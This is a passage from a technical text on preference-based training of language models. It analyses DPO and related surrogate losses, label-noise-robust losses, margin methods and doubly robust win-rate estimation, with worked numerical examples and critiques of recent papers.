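A comparison can be treated as a classification example whose input is the prompt and the two responses, and whose label is +1 if the labeller preferred the first response and −1 if they preferred the second. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) builds on this view. A reward model is a restricted classifier that scores each response separately and predicts the winner from the sign of the score gap $\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)$, whereas a general classifier could combine the two responses in any way. Because of this restriction, swapping the responses flips the reward model's prediction, and its predictions can never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

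The natural aim is to order as few pairs wrongly as possible. The 0–1 loss counts these mistakes, but a small change in a score usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a smoother function of the scores. The Bradley–Terry fit uses the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z}) = -\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. This is logistic regression with pairs as examples, and using a neural network only makes the scores more flexible. The loss is 0.69 for a tie, 0.31 when the model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 lower.

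### The derivation of DPO

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty satisfies $r = \beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues use this equation in reverse. Any policy $\pi$ that gives every response a positive probability is the penalised optimum for some reward function, so each policy has an implied reward:

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

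The incomputable $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the score gap between two responses to the same prompt:

$$z = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO puts this gap into the logistic loss and adjusts $\pi$ to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(z)$ over the comparisons. A language model can calculate the probability of any given text directly, so training does not require sampling responses. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL penalty is now only implicit, through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the score.

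For the egg prompt with $\beta=1$, the penalised optimum multiplies A's reference probability by 2.65 and B's by 0.97. The logarithms of these factors, 0.97 and −0.03, differ by 1, which is the true reward gap between A and B.

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss also maximises the penalised objective for the reward function with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. DPO is therefore an exact reformulation of the two-stage pipeline, provided training finds the global minimum and the available policies correspond to the available reward functions.

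The reformulation doesn't carry over the KL penalty on responses outside the data. Suppose every comparison is between A and B. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.052, B 0.028 and C 0.92 has nearly the same score gap between A and B as the penalised optimum, and so nearly the same DPO loss. But its expected reward is 0.13, far below the reference policy's 0.70. C appears in no comparison, so the loss doesn't penalise the policy for giving it almost all the probability. Tang and colleagues likewise find that DPO-type losses regularise in a way that depends on the dataset and generally differs from the intended KL penalty.

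### Other convex losses

The substitution works with any reasonable classification loss $f(z)$, not just the logistic loss. Each loss gives a reward-fitting method and, with the log-probability ratios as scores, a policy-fitting method. Existing methods of this kind include identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The table lists the losses that Tang and colleagues consider, with their values at four score gaps.

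| Loss | $f(z)$ | Policy method | $z=-1$ | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | DPO | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-z)$ | SLiC | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | IPO | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | None named | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-z)^2$ | None named | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^z)^2$ | None named | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

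All but the Savage loss are convex. The Savage loss levels off at 1 for badly misordered pairs.

The losses differ most on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so if labellers always prefer one response, DPO pushes the other's probability towards zero however large $\beta$ is. The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches 1. The squared loss is as large at a gap of 3 as at a gap of −1, which keeps the policy closer to the reference.

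The scores from the two losses also have different meanings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant, while the squared loss recovers each response's average probability of winning, up to scale and a constant. For the egg prompt, with opponents drawn from the reference policy, these probabilities are 0.76 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.35 for C. The order is right, but the gaps are 0.19 and 0.21, while the true reward gaps are both 1.

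The choice of loss may matter less in practice than these differences suggest. Tang and colleagues compared several of the losses in a controlled setting and on a summarisation task, and found that they performed similarly after tuning $\beta$ for each.

### What equal costs mean

The formulas in the table depend on a pair only through the model's own score gap $z$, not the true reward gap. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025), a preprint that sorts 33 training objectives by algebraic form, finds pair-dependent weights in KTO, WPO and BCO but not in DPO, IPO or SLiC. The weights it identifies in KTO aren't true reward gaps either, because they depend on whether a response counts as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The preprint's notion of equivalence is coarse, since it puts variants of DPO that correct for label noise in the same class as DPO.

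DPO may seem to weight pairs differently because its gradient contains a weight. Differentiating the loss for one comparison gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong winner, so it weights each pair by the model's error rather than by how much that error matters. At the start of training, $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $z=0$, so every pair has weight 0.5. Later, a pair with a true gap of 0.1 that the model misorders by 2 has weight 0.88, while a pair with a true gap of 2 that the model orders correctly by 1 has weight 0.27.

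The true gap does have an indirect effect, because labellers agree more often when it is large. If they prefer the first response with probability $p$, and $z$ now stands for the first response's score minus the second's, the average update to the score gap is proportional to $p-\sigma(z)$. At the start of training, $p-\sigma(z)$ is 0.23 for a true gap of 1, 0.38 for a gap of 2 and 0.50 for a gap of 6. The effect levels off because labels are almost unanimous once the true gap is large.

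Equal costs matter when a model can't order every pair correctly. Misordering a pair raises the expected rate of disagreement with the labels by $2p-1$, which is 0.76 for a reward gap of 2 and 0.995 for a gap of 6. Suppose a model must misorder either two pairs with a gap of 2 or one pair with a gap of 6, and a policy will face each choice equally often. Minimising disagreement means misordering the single pair, because 0.995 is less than 1.52, but this loses 6 units of reward instead of 4.

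This trade-off does not arise when the model can represent the true reward. If the Bradley–Terry model also holds and data are unlimited, the logistic loss is smallest when every score gap equals the true reward gap, so equal weights do no harm.

### When a small loss implies the right order

A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it always gives the score gap the same sign as the majority preference. For a convex loss with a slope at zero, the condition is that $f'(0)<0$. To see why, suppose that a fraction $p>\tfrac12$ of labellers prefer the first response. The expected loss at score gap $z$ is

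$$p\,f(z)+(1-p)\,f(-z)$$

and its slope at $z=0$ is $(2p-1)f'(0)$, which is negative. Since the expected loss is convex, any minimum must lie at a positive $z$, so the first response gets the higher score.

For the logistic loss there is also a bound for models that are close to the minimum. Let the ranking regret be the rate of wrongly ordered comparisons minus the lowest achievable rate, and let the logistic regret be the excess logistic loss. If the model may be any function, a standard information inequality (Pinsker's) gives

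$$\text{ranking regret}\le\sqrt{2\times\text{logistic regret}}$$

A logistic regret of 0.005 therefore allows a ranking regret of at most 0.1.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use calibration to argue that the reward function with the lowest expected loss ranks all responses correctly. They assume that the better response wins more than half the time and that every pair of responses can appear in the data. They also assume that the learner has unlimited data and can choose any reward function.

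The argument treats each pair separately, so it also requires a single reward function that is best on every pair. The assumption about majorities doesn't guarantee that one exists. Suppose 51% of labellers prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. The majorities agree with the order A, B, C. If all three pairs are equally common, the logistic fit matches each response's total number of wins. When each response is compared once with each of the others, A wins 1.02 times on average and B wins 1.48 times, so the fit places B about 0.7 above A. Fitting with the squared loss also puts B above A. Calibration is enough for the logistic loss when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the true reward is then the best fit to every pair.

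### Why the right order does not bound regret

Nishimori and colleagues also prove that a reward function that ranks responses in the right order leads to a policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. They assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and that the responses aren't all equally good. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement of any particular size.

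For the egg prompt with $\beta=1$, multiplying the true rewards by 0.01 or by 100 leaves their order unchanged but changes the resulting policy. With a factor of 0.01, the policy's expected reward is 0.706, compared with 0.700 before training, and its regret in plain reward is still 1.29. With a factor of 100, the policy practically always answers A, which is optimal in plain reward but worse than no training in the penalised objective.

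A policy that picks the highest-scoring response depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfect order gives it zero plain regret. But a nearly perfect order may still lead it to pick a bad response. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 responses correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It has misordered 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, yet the policy picks the worst response every time.

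### Dropping the pairs altogether

If only the order of responses matters, the Bradley–Terry model may be an unnecessary restriction. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. They prove that a reward model must have nearly the right order if it nearly always agrees with the labels.

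This guarantee is an error bound, so label noise limits it just as it limits the error bounds for cost-sensitive reductions. If the model disagrees with a fraction $e$ of the labels, the theorem guarantees the right order on at most a fraction $1-4\sqrt{e}$ of pairs, minus an allowance for pairs with unreliable labels. The guarantee covers at most 60% of pairs when disagreement is 1%, and none when it is 6.25%, which is far below the rate at which human labellers disagree with one another.

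The proposed alternative is a classifier that evaluates one response at a time. It splits each comparison into two examples, a win and a loss, and learns to predict whether a response won. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. For the egg prompt, with opponents drawn from the reference policy, an ideal classifier would score A at 1.15, B at 0.28 and C at −0.60. These scores put the responses in the right order, but the gaps between them are about 0.87 instead of 1. Because the classifier doesn't need pairs, developers can use standard tools such as LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees.

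Sun and colleagues compared this approach with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 training runs. They generated responses with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The researchers used existing reward models in place of human labellers, and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They then used each trained reward model to select the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the selected responses with the existing reward models.

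The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, with both neural networks and LightGBM, and their advantage held at every number of labels tested. This is surprising because the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the classifiers were based on a less accurate description of the data. The classifiers also lost less performance as the share of wrong labels grew, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, about 16% of their labels would go against the majority, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

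In another experiment, the simulated labeller compared responses to different prompts. This produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. The experiment didn't test whether people find such comparisons hard, as they might when comparing a good answer about eggs with a fair answer about tax.

Choosing the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of their scores, so it favours methods that recover the order but distort the gaps between scores. The experiments don't show how the classifiers would perform in penalised policy training, where the gaps also matter.

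### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

Another way to handle wrong labels is to change the loss. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every $z$. An example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$, for which $K=1$. Suppose each label flips with probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, regardless of the pair. If $R$ is the expected loss on clean labels, the expected loss on the flipped data is

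$$(1-\varepsilon)R+\varepsilon(K-R) = (1-2\varepsilon)R+\varepsilon K$$

The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so they don't change which reward function minimises it. The logistic loss lacks this property. A symmetric loss can also give outliers little weight. If the model scores the rejected response 3 higher than the preferred one, that label gets a weight of 0.95 in the gradient of the logistic loss but only 0.05 in that of the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric.

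Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to label noise that favours one position. Suppose the first response is the correct choice in 80% of pairs, and the labels for those pairs are always right, but half the labels for the other 20% are flipped. Swapping the two responses at random makes this equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 10%. The extension covers an annotator who favours one model's answers, if those answers always appear in the same position.

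The researchers first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With no added label flips, the reward model ordered 89.8% of test pairs correctly when trained with the logistic loss and 91.2% when trained with the sigmoid loss. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 58.3% with the logistic loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss.

SymPO is a policy method that uses DPO's log-probability ratios as the scores in a symmetric loss. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. The table gives the win rates of the resulting answers against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

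| Dataset | Added flips | DPO | SymPO with sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | None | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| Anthropic HH | 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are much smaller than the theory might suggest, partly because DPO itself lost only about five points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires unlimited data. They also acknowledge that their noise model assumes the same error rate for every pair, whereas real labellers make more mistakes when the two responses are similar.

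Symmetric losses also discard the size of the reward gap. If labellers prefer the first response with probability $p>\tfrac12$, the expected sigmoid loss is $(2p-1)\ell(z)$ plus a constant. This keeps falling as the gap $z$ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, even when only 51% of labellers prefer the first response. In SymPO, this pushes the policy ever further from the reference on every pair, so minimizing the loss no longer gives the intended trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

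### The inconsistency argument for restricted models

Calibration assumes that the learner can choose any function, but a neural network can represent only some functions. Mohri and Zhong (2026) conclude in *Mind the Gap* that, for function classes typical of neural networks, a small excess in the losses used for reward modelling and DPO gives no meaningful guarantee of a small excess ranking error. Both excesses are measured relative to the best model in the class.

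Their theorem requires that for any pair of responses, some model in the class ranks the two correctly. For any positive number, however small, there must also be a pair whose scores differ by at most that number under every model in the class. The class must also include a model that scores every response as zero.

The proof uses a dataset with only one pair, on which all labellers agree. Suppose no model can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. The lowest possible logistic loss is then 0.688. A model that scores everything as zero has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but the theorem counts its tie as an error, so its ranking regret is 1. As the 0.01 limit shrinks toward zero, the excess loss does too, while the ranking regret stays at 1. Therefore, no useful bound can hold for every dataset.

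The proof is valid, but the paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Every tied or misordered pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. A loss of 0.1 on new comparisons guarantees an error rate below 15%. In the proof, only the excess loss over the best model in the class goes to zero. The loss itself stays near 0.69, from which a developer could tell that the model had learned almost nothing.

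The conclusion also depends on having a pair that labellers rank unanimously but the models can't separate. This can't happen if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the class contains the true reward. If no model in the class separates two responses by more than 0.01, their true reward gap is at most 0.01, so labellers are split almost evenly and misordering the pair adds at most 0.005 to the error rate. More generally, when the class contains the true reward, the square-root bound above still holds without a margin.

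It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models are continuous functions and so must give some pairs nearly equal scores. But they also prove that DPO is consistent on a finite set of comparisons with unanimous, non-contradictory labels, if some model orders every pair correctly and its output scores can be multiplied by any positive number. These two results can't apply to the same class of scores. If a model scores one response slightly above another, multiplying its scores by a large enough number gives a model in the class that scores that response far above the other. The negative result is therefore relevant to models whose output scores are limited, for example because training changes only a few weights or stops early.

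Even where the theorem applies, a ranking error doesn't determine how much reward the policy loses. Two texts with nearly the same score may be interchangeable, or they may differ in a way that matters, as "boil for 10 minutes" and "boil for 100 minutes" do.

### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose replacing $f(z)$ with $f(z-\gamma)$, so the loss stays high until the winner leads by a margin of about $\gamma$. They bound the ranking regret by the excess of the new loss divided by $f(-\gamma)$, plus an approximation gap. This gap is the lowest achievable value of the new loss divided by $f(-\gamma)$, minus the lowest achievable error rate.

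The margin doesn't solve the problem in the proof. If no model can separate the pair by more than 0.01, the approximation gap with $\gamma=1$ and the logistic loss is 0.99, so the bound allows the model to be wrong almost all the time.

Label noise is a further obstacle. In the egg example, 73% of labellers prefer A to B. If the model can be any function, the approximation gap for this pair at $\gamma=1$ is 0.52. This is more than the largest possible ranking regret, 0.46, so even perfect training can't make the bound guarantee the right order. A larger margin reduces the gap, but for any convex loss it can't fall below 0.27, the share of labels that go against the majority, because the average of the losses at $z$ and $-z$ is at least the loss at zero.

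A stricter version of the theory gives a true regret bound. If every model in the class separates every pair by at least $\gamma$, the ranking regret is at most the logistic regret divided by $\beta\gamma$. But the researchers point out that a continuous model can't satisfy this condition if its preference between two responses changes from one prompt to another, because the score gap must pass through zero. So the results don't support their claim that a margin is necessary for consistency in general, and the version they recommend in practice has a weaker guarantee.

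The practical method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), uses a larger margin for responses that differ more in meaning. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(z-\tau D)$, where $D$ is the distance between numerical representations of the two responses and $\tau$ sets the scale. In theory, each pair's loss should also be divided by a factor that depends on the pair's margin, but SA-DPO omits this division.

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant with the same margin for every pair and no reference policy. The table shows the share of test pairs that each method ordered correctly. Distinct pairs are those with above-median distance, and hard pairs are the most ambiguous fifth.

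| Model and dataset | Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Hard | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k | Distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k | Ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

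An automated judge also preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's on 58.5% of 200 prompts. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%, so the advantage is probably real but could be small.

The other experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of near-synonyms, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 while SA-DPO reached 0.003. The researchers attribute this difference to SA-DPO relaxing its margin for similar responses. But DPO has no margin to relax, and the two losses are almost identical when $D$ is close to zero. SA-DPO also separated the synonyms more than DPO did, with a score gap of 6.3 compared with 1.7. Some other difference in training probably explains the result.

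Another experiment used a target margin of 1 to compare losses on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with the squared loss and 99.7% with a cubed hinge loss. The researchers had predicted this order, because losses that rise more steeply for misordered pairs have a smaller approximation gap when a model's scores are limited. But labellers disagree too often on this dataset for a model to plausibly reach 99.7% on new comparisons, so the model had probably memorised its training labels.

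SA-DPO departs slightly from equal costs because pairs with larger margins get more weight in the gradient. At the start of training, a pair with the average margin of 0.7 has a weight of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a pair of synonyms. The margin is based on distance in meaning, which is a poor guide to difference in quality. "Boil for 10 minutes" and "boil for 100 minutes" are close in wording and probably in their numerical representations, while two equally good answers may share hardly any words. Mohri and Zhong suggest basing the margin on the gap in a separate reward model's scores instead, so that the loss would include an estimate of the cost of each mistake.

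## Turning a comparison into a cost

SA-DPO's margins are guesses at the cost of each mistake. Comparisons can supply the real cost if the goal is a high win rate against a fixed opponent, because each label is then a noisy observation of that cost. If the goal is high reward, the cost of a mistake is a reward gap, and labels give information about reward gaps only through the link function.

### Win rate against a fixed opponent

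Suppose the opponent is the reference policy, and both responses in every comparison are independent samples from it. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats the opponent's response to the same prompt. The cost of $y$ is then $1-q(y)$, the probability of losing. For the egg prompt, the costs are 0.24 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.65 for C. These costs are defined even if no reward function explains the preferences, as when the preferences form a cycle.

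The winner of a single comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the cost of every response:

$$\hat c(y) = 1-\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=y_w\}}{2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response $y$ has two chances to appear in a comparison, each with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and then wins with probability $q(y)$. It is therefore the winner with probability $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y)$, and dividing by $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ leaves $q(y)$. In the egg example, A wins 30.4% of comparisons. Each win gives A a cost of $1-1/0.4=-1.5$, and every other comparison gives it a cost of 1. The average is $0.304\times(-1.5)+0.696\times 1=0.24$, as it should be.

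Dividing by the sampling probability in this way is called importance weighting. Averaging over the responses that a policy $\pi$ would give turns the formula into an estimate of the policy's win rate:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]$$

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent identity without the Bradley–Terry model. Maximising win rate is therefore exactly a cost-sensitive classification problem, and an oracle that finds the lowest-cost policy in a class solves it. When there are only two options, the two-option identity turns the problem into weighted binary classification.

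The number of comparisons needed depends on $W$, the largest value of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The regret bound for a finite class of policies is multiplied by $W/2$, because a single estimate has a range of $W/2$. For the egg prompt, $W$ can be as large as 5, so with a million policies and 10,000 comparisons the bound is 0.15, compared with 0.06 when the learner can look up every cost.

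Win rate is also arguably the natural goal. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone is a win rate against a stated opponent, possibly after transforming the win probabilities. The paper excludes accuracy on a fixed set of pairs because those pairs may contain responses that the policy would rarely give.

### Why long texts break the estimate

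The reduction is exact only under certain conditions. Developers must know how likely the sampling policy was to give each response, and that policy must also be the opponent. Xu and colleagues point out that the responses in a dataset may come from a different model or a mixture of models, so these probabilities may be unknown. The sampling policy must have some chance of producing every response that the trained policy might give. The prompts and labellers must be representative, and the opponent must stay the same during training. If a policy plays against itself, for example, the costs change whenever the policy does.

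Even when all of this holds, the estimate can be useless for long texts. Suppose that for each token the reference policy chooses between two options with equal probability, while the trained policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio for a text of $T$ tokens is a product of $T$ factors, each either 1.2 or 0.8. Its average is always 1, but the average of its square is $1.04^T$, which is about 50 for 100 tokens and 330 million for 500.

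If each label is a coin flip, estimating the win rate with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 5,000 comparisons at 100 tokens and 33 billion at 500. At 500 tokens, the median ratio is about 0.00004. Nearly every comparison then gets almost no weight, and the estimate depends on a few comparisons with very large weights, which the dataset probably doesn't contain.

The KL penalty helps only by keeping the policy close to the reference. The average squared ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the reference over whole texts. A policy with a divergence of 10 therefore has an average squared ratio of at least 22,000.

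Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that ratios of whole-text probabilities can be unstable and have high variance, but show that the ratio for a best-of-$N$ policy depends only on the rank of the response's score. If a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's responses score lower and ties are negligible, the ratio is $Nu^{N-1}$. However long the text is, this ratio never exceeds $N$, and for $N=16$ its average square is about 8.3. Scoring extra samples gives an estimate of the rank without access to the model's probabilities.

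Schweisthal and colleagues use this ratio to estimate average reward from data with one numerical reward per prompt, but it would also work in the win-rate formula. The drawback is a much smaller class of policies, because only $N$ is left to learn when the scoring program is fixed.

### Adding a preference model

Another way to estimate the win rate is to fit a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$, which predicts the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and apply it to samples from the new policy. This avoids the ratios but carries over any error in $\hat g$. Xu and colleagues combine the two methods in a doubly robust estimate. Let $Z$ be 1 if the labeller prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the prompt, each comparison contributes

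$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big]+\tfrac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)$$

The first part is the preference model's estimate. The second part corrects it using the difference between the actual label and the prediction. If $\hat g$ is right, this difference averages to zero, so wrong ratios add no bias. If the ratios are right, the correction cancels the error in $\hat g$ on average.

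The table applies each method to the policy that always answers A, whose true win rate is 0.76. The middle column shows the average estimate if developers believe A's sampling probability is 0.25 when it is really 0.2. The last column assumes the correct probability and 1,000 comparisons.

| Method | Average estimate, correct probability | Average estimate, wrong probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
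| Importance weighting | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.036 |
| Preference model that always predicts ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correct preference model | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Doubly robust, model always predicts ½ | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.021 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.017 |

Even an uninformative preference model improves on importance weighting, because the correction then uses the loser as well as the winner. But an exactly correct model gives the most precise estimate without the correction, which protects against errors in the model but adds variance.

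Xu and colleagues checked this on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. They estimated the win rate of a DPO-trained policy whose true win rate was 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the sampling probabilities wrong by taking them from a model without the fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimate had a much smaller error when at least one of the two was right. When both were wrong, the estimate barely improved beyond 800 comparisons.

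Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Up to constant factors, its win rate falls short of the best in the class by at most

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}+\frac{v}{n}+\left\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right\|\cdot\|\hat g-g^*\|$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $g^*$ is the true preference function, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the estimated sampling policy and the norms are root-mean-square errors. Because the errors multiply, errors of 0.1 in both the sampling probabilities and the preference model add only about 0.01. The bound requires $v$ to be finite, an exact maximiser of the objective, and estimates of $\hat g$ and $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that don't depend on the comparisons used for training. It also requires a fixed upper limit on the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$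 for every policy in the class. The constant factors hide this limit, so the problem with long texts remains.

Xu and colleagues also bound the regret in plain reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The reward model's error enters PPO's bound in full, as does the reference policy's error in DPO's bound, while the two errors enter DRPO's bound only as a product. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that DRPO does better on any particular problem. They also assume that the policy class contains the policy that always gives the best response. That policy's probability ratio to the reference policy is $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the best response, which is extremely large for a long text.

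The trained version of DRPO clips large ratios, giving up unbiasedness for stability. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4o, it beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. The 98.5% was against IPO, which maximises the same win rate when data are unlimited, so the gap must come from differences in estimation or tuning rather than the choice of goal. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DRPO beat PPO 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO when all three used the Bradley–Terry model. With a more general preference model, DRPO was the best method on that dataset.

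### When the goal is reward

When the goal is to maximize reward, no rule can turn a single label into an unbiased cost under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a rule estimates the reward gap as $a$ after a win and $b$ after a loss. If the first response wins with probability $p$, the average estimate is $pa+(1-p)b$, which is linear in $p$, while the true gap, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is not. The learner therefore has to estimate $p$ first and then convert it to a reward gap, which makes the reduction approximate. With the linear link $\Phi(z)=(z+1)/2$, the gap is $2p-1$, so scoring each win as 1 and each loss as −1 gives an unbiased estimate.

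The conversion matters because it determines how the learner trades prompts off against each other. Suppose a model must use the same style for every prompt, either detailed or brief. On 30% of prompts the detailed style is better by 4 units of reward, and on the other 70% the brief style is better by 1. The detailed style has the higher average reward, since $0.3\times4-0.7\times1=0.5$. But under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins only

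$$0.3\,\sigma(4)+0.7\,\sigma(-1)=0.3\times0.982+0.7\times0.269\approx0.48$$

of comparisons with the brief style. The link function compresses large gaps. A gap of 4 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 98%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 73%, so a gap four times as large counts only about twice as much. Maximising win rate selects the brief style and loses 0.5 units of reward per prompt.

A logistic fit has the same problem if it must also give each style one score for all prompts. It matches the overall rate of 48% and puts the brief style ahead by 0.07. A reward model that uses the prompt would learn gaps of 4 and −1, and averaging them would select the detailed style.

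Xu and colleagues remark that maximising win rate and maximising reward select the same policy under the Bradley–Terry model. This is true when the policy can choose its response to each prompt separately, because the response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate. The two objectives can select different policies only when the policy class forces a compromise between prompts. *Preference learning made easy* expresses average reward as a kind of win rate that converts each probability to log-odds before averaging. Preference data don't determine whether to make this conversion.

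### When the link is unknown

The 30/70 example has a clear answer only because the link is known. The same win probabilities, 98.2% and 73.1%, could come from reward gaps of 2 and 1 with a steeper link. The average advantage of the detailed style would then be $0.3\times2-0.7\times1=-0.1$, so the brief style would be better. With only two styles to compare, we could not tell which explanation is right, however much data we had.

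Adding a third response to the same prompt can show how win rates relate to gaps in quality. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C is twice the gap in either pair. The win rate of A over C then shows how often a response wins when the gap doubles. Longer chains give the win rates for larger multiples of the gap. If the first response in a chain of four 73% steps beats the last 98.2% of the time, a 98.2% preference counts as much as four 73% preferences.

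Kallus (2025) builds a theory on this idea in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. He assumes that the probability of winning depends only on the reward gap, through a single unknown increasing function. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose KL divergence from the reference stays within a fixed budget. The theory also covers some other divergences. Fixing the budget removes the need to know the scale of the rewards. For the egg prompt with a budget of 0.32, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same policy as rewards of 20, 10 and 0.

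If the policy class contains the best policy, DPO's score gap for that policy is the true reward gap divided by a constant. Some increasing link therefore fits the labels, and the learner can search for a policy and a link together. Kallus analyses three ways to do so:

| Method | How it handles the link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy | Reaches the best policy with unlimited data, but with no known rate |
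| OSPO | Estimates how often the label is a win at each score gap, then uses the estimate in the loss | Error of order $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$ for simple classes |
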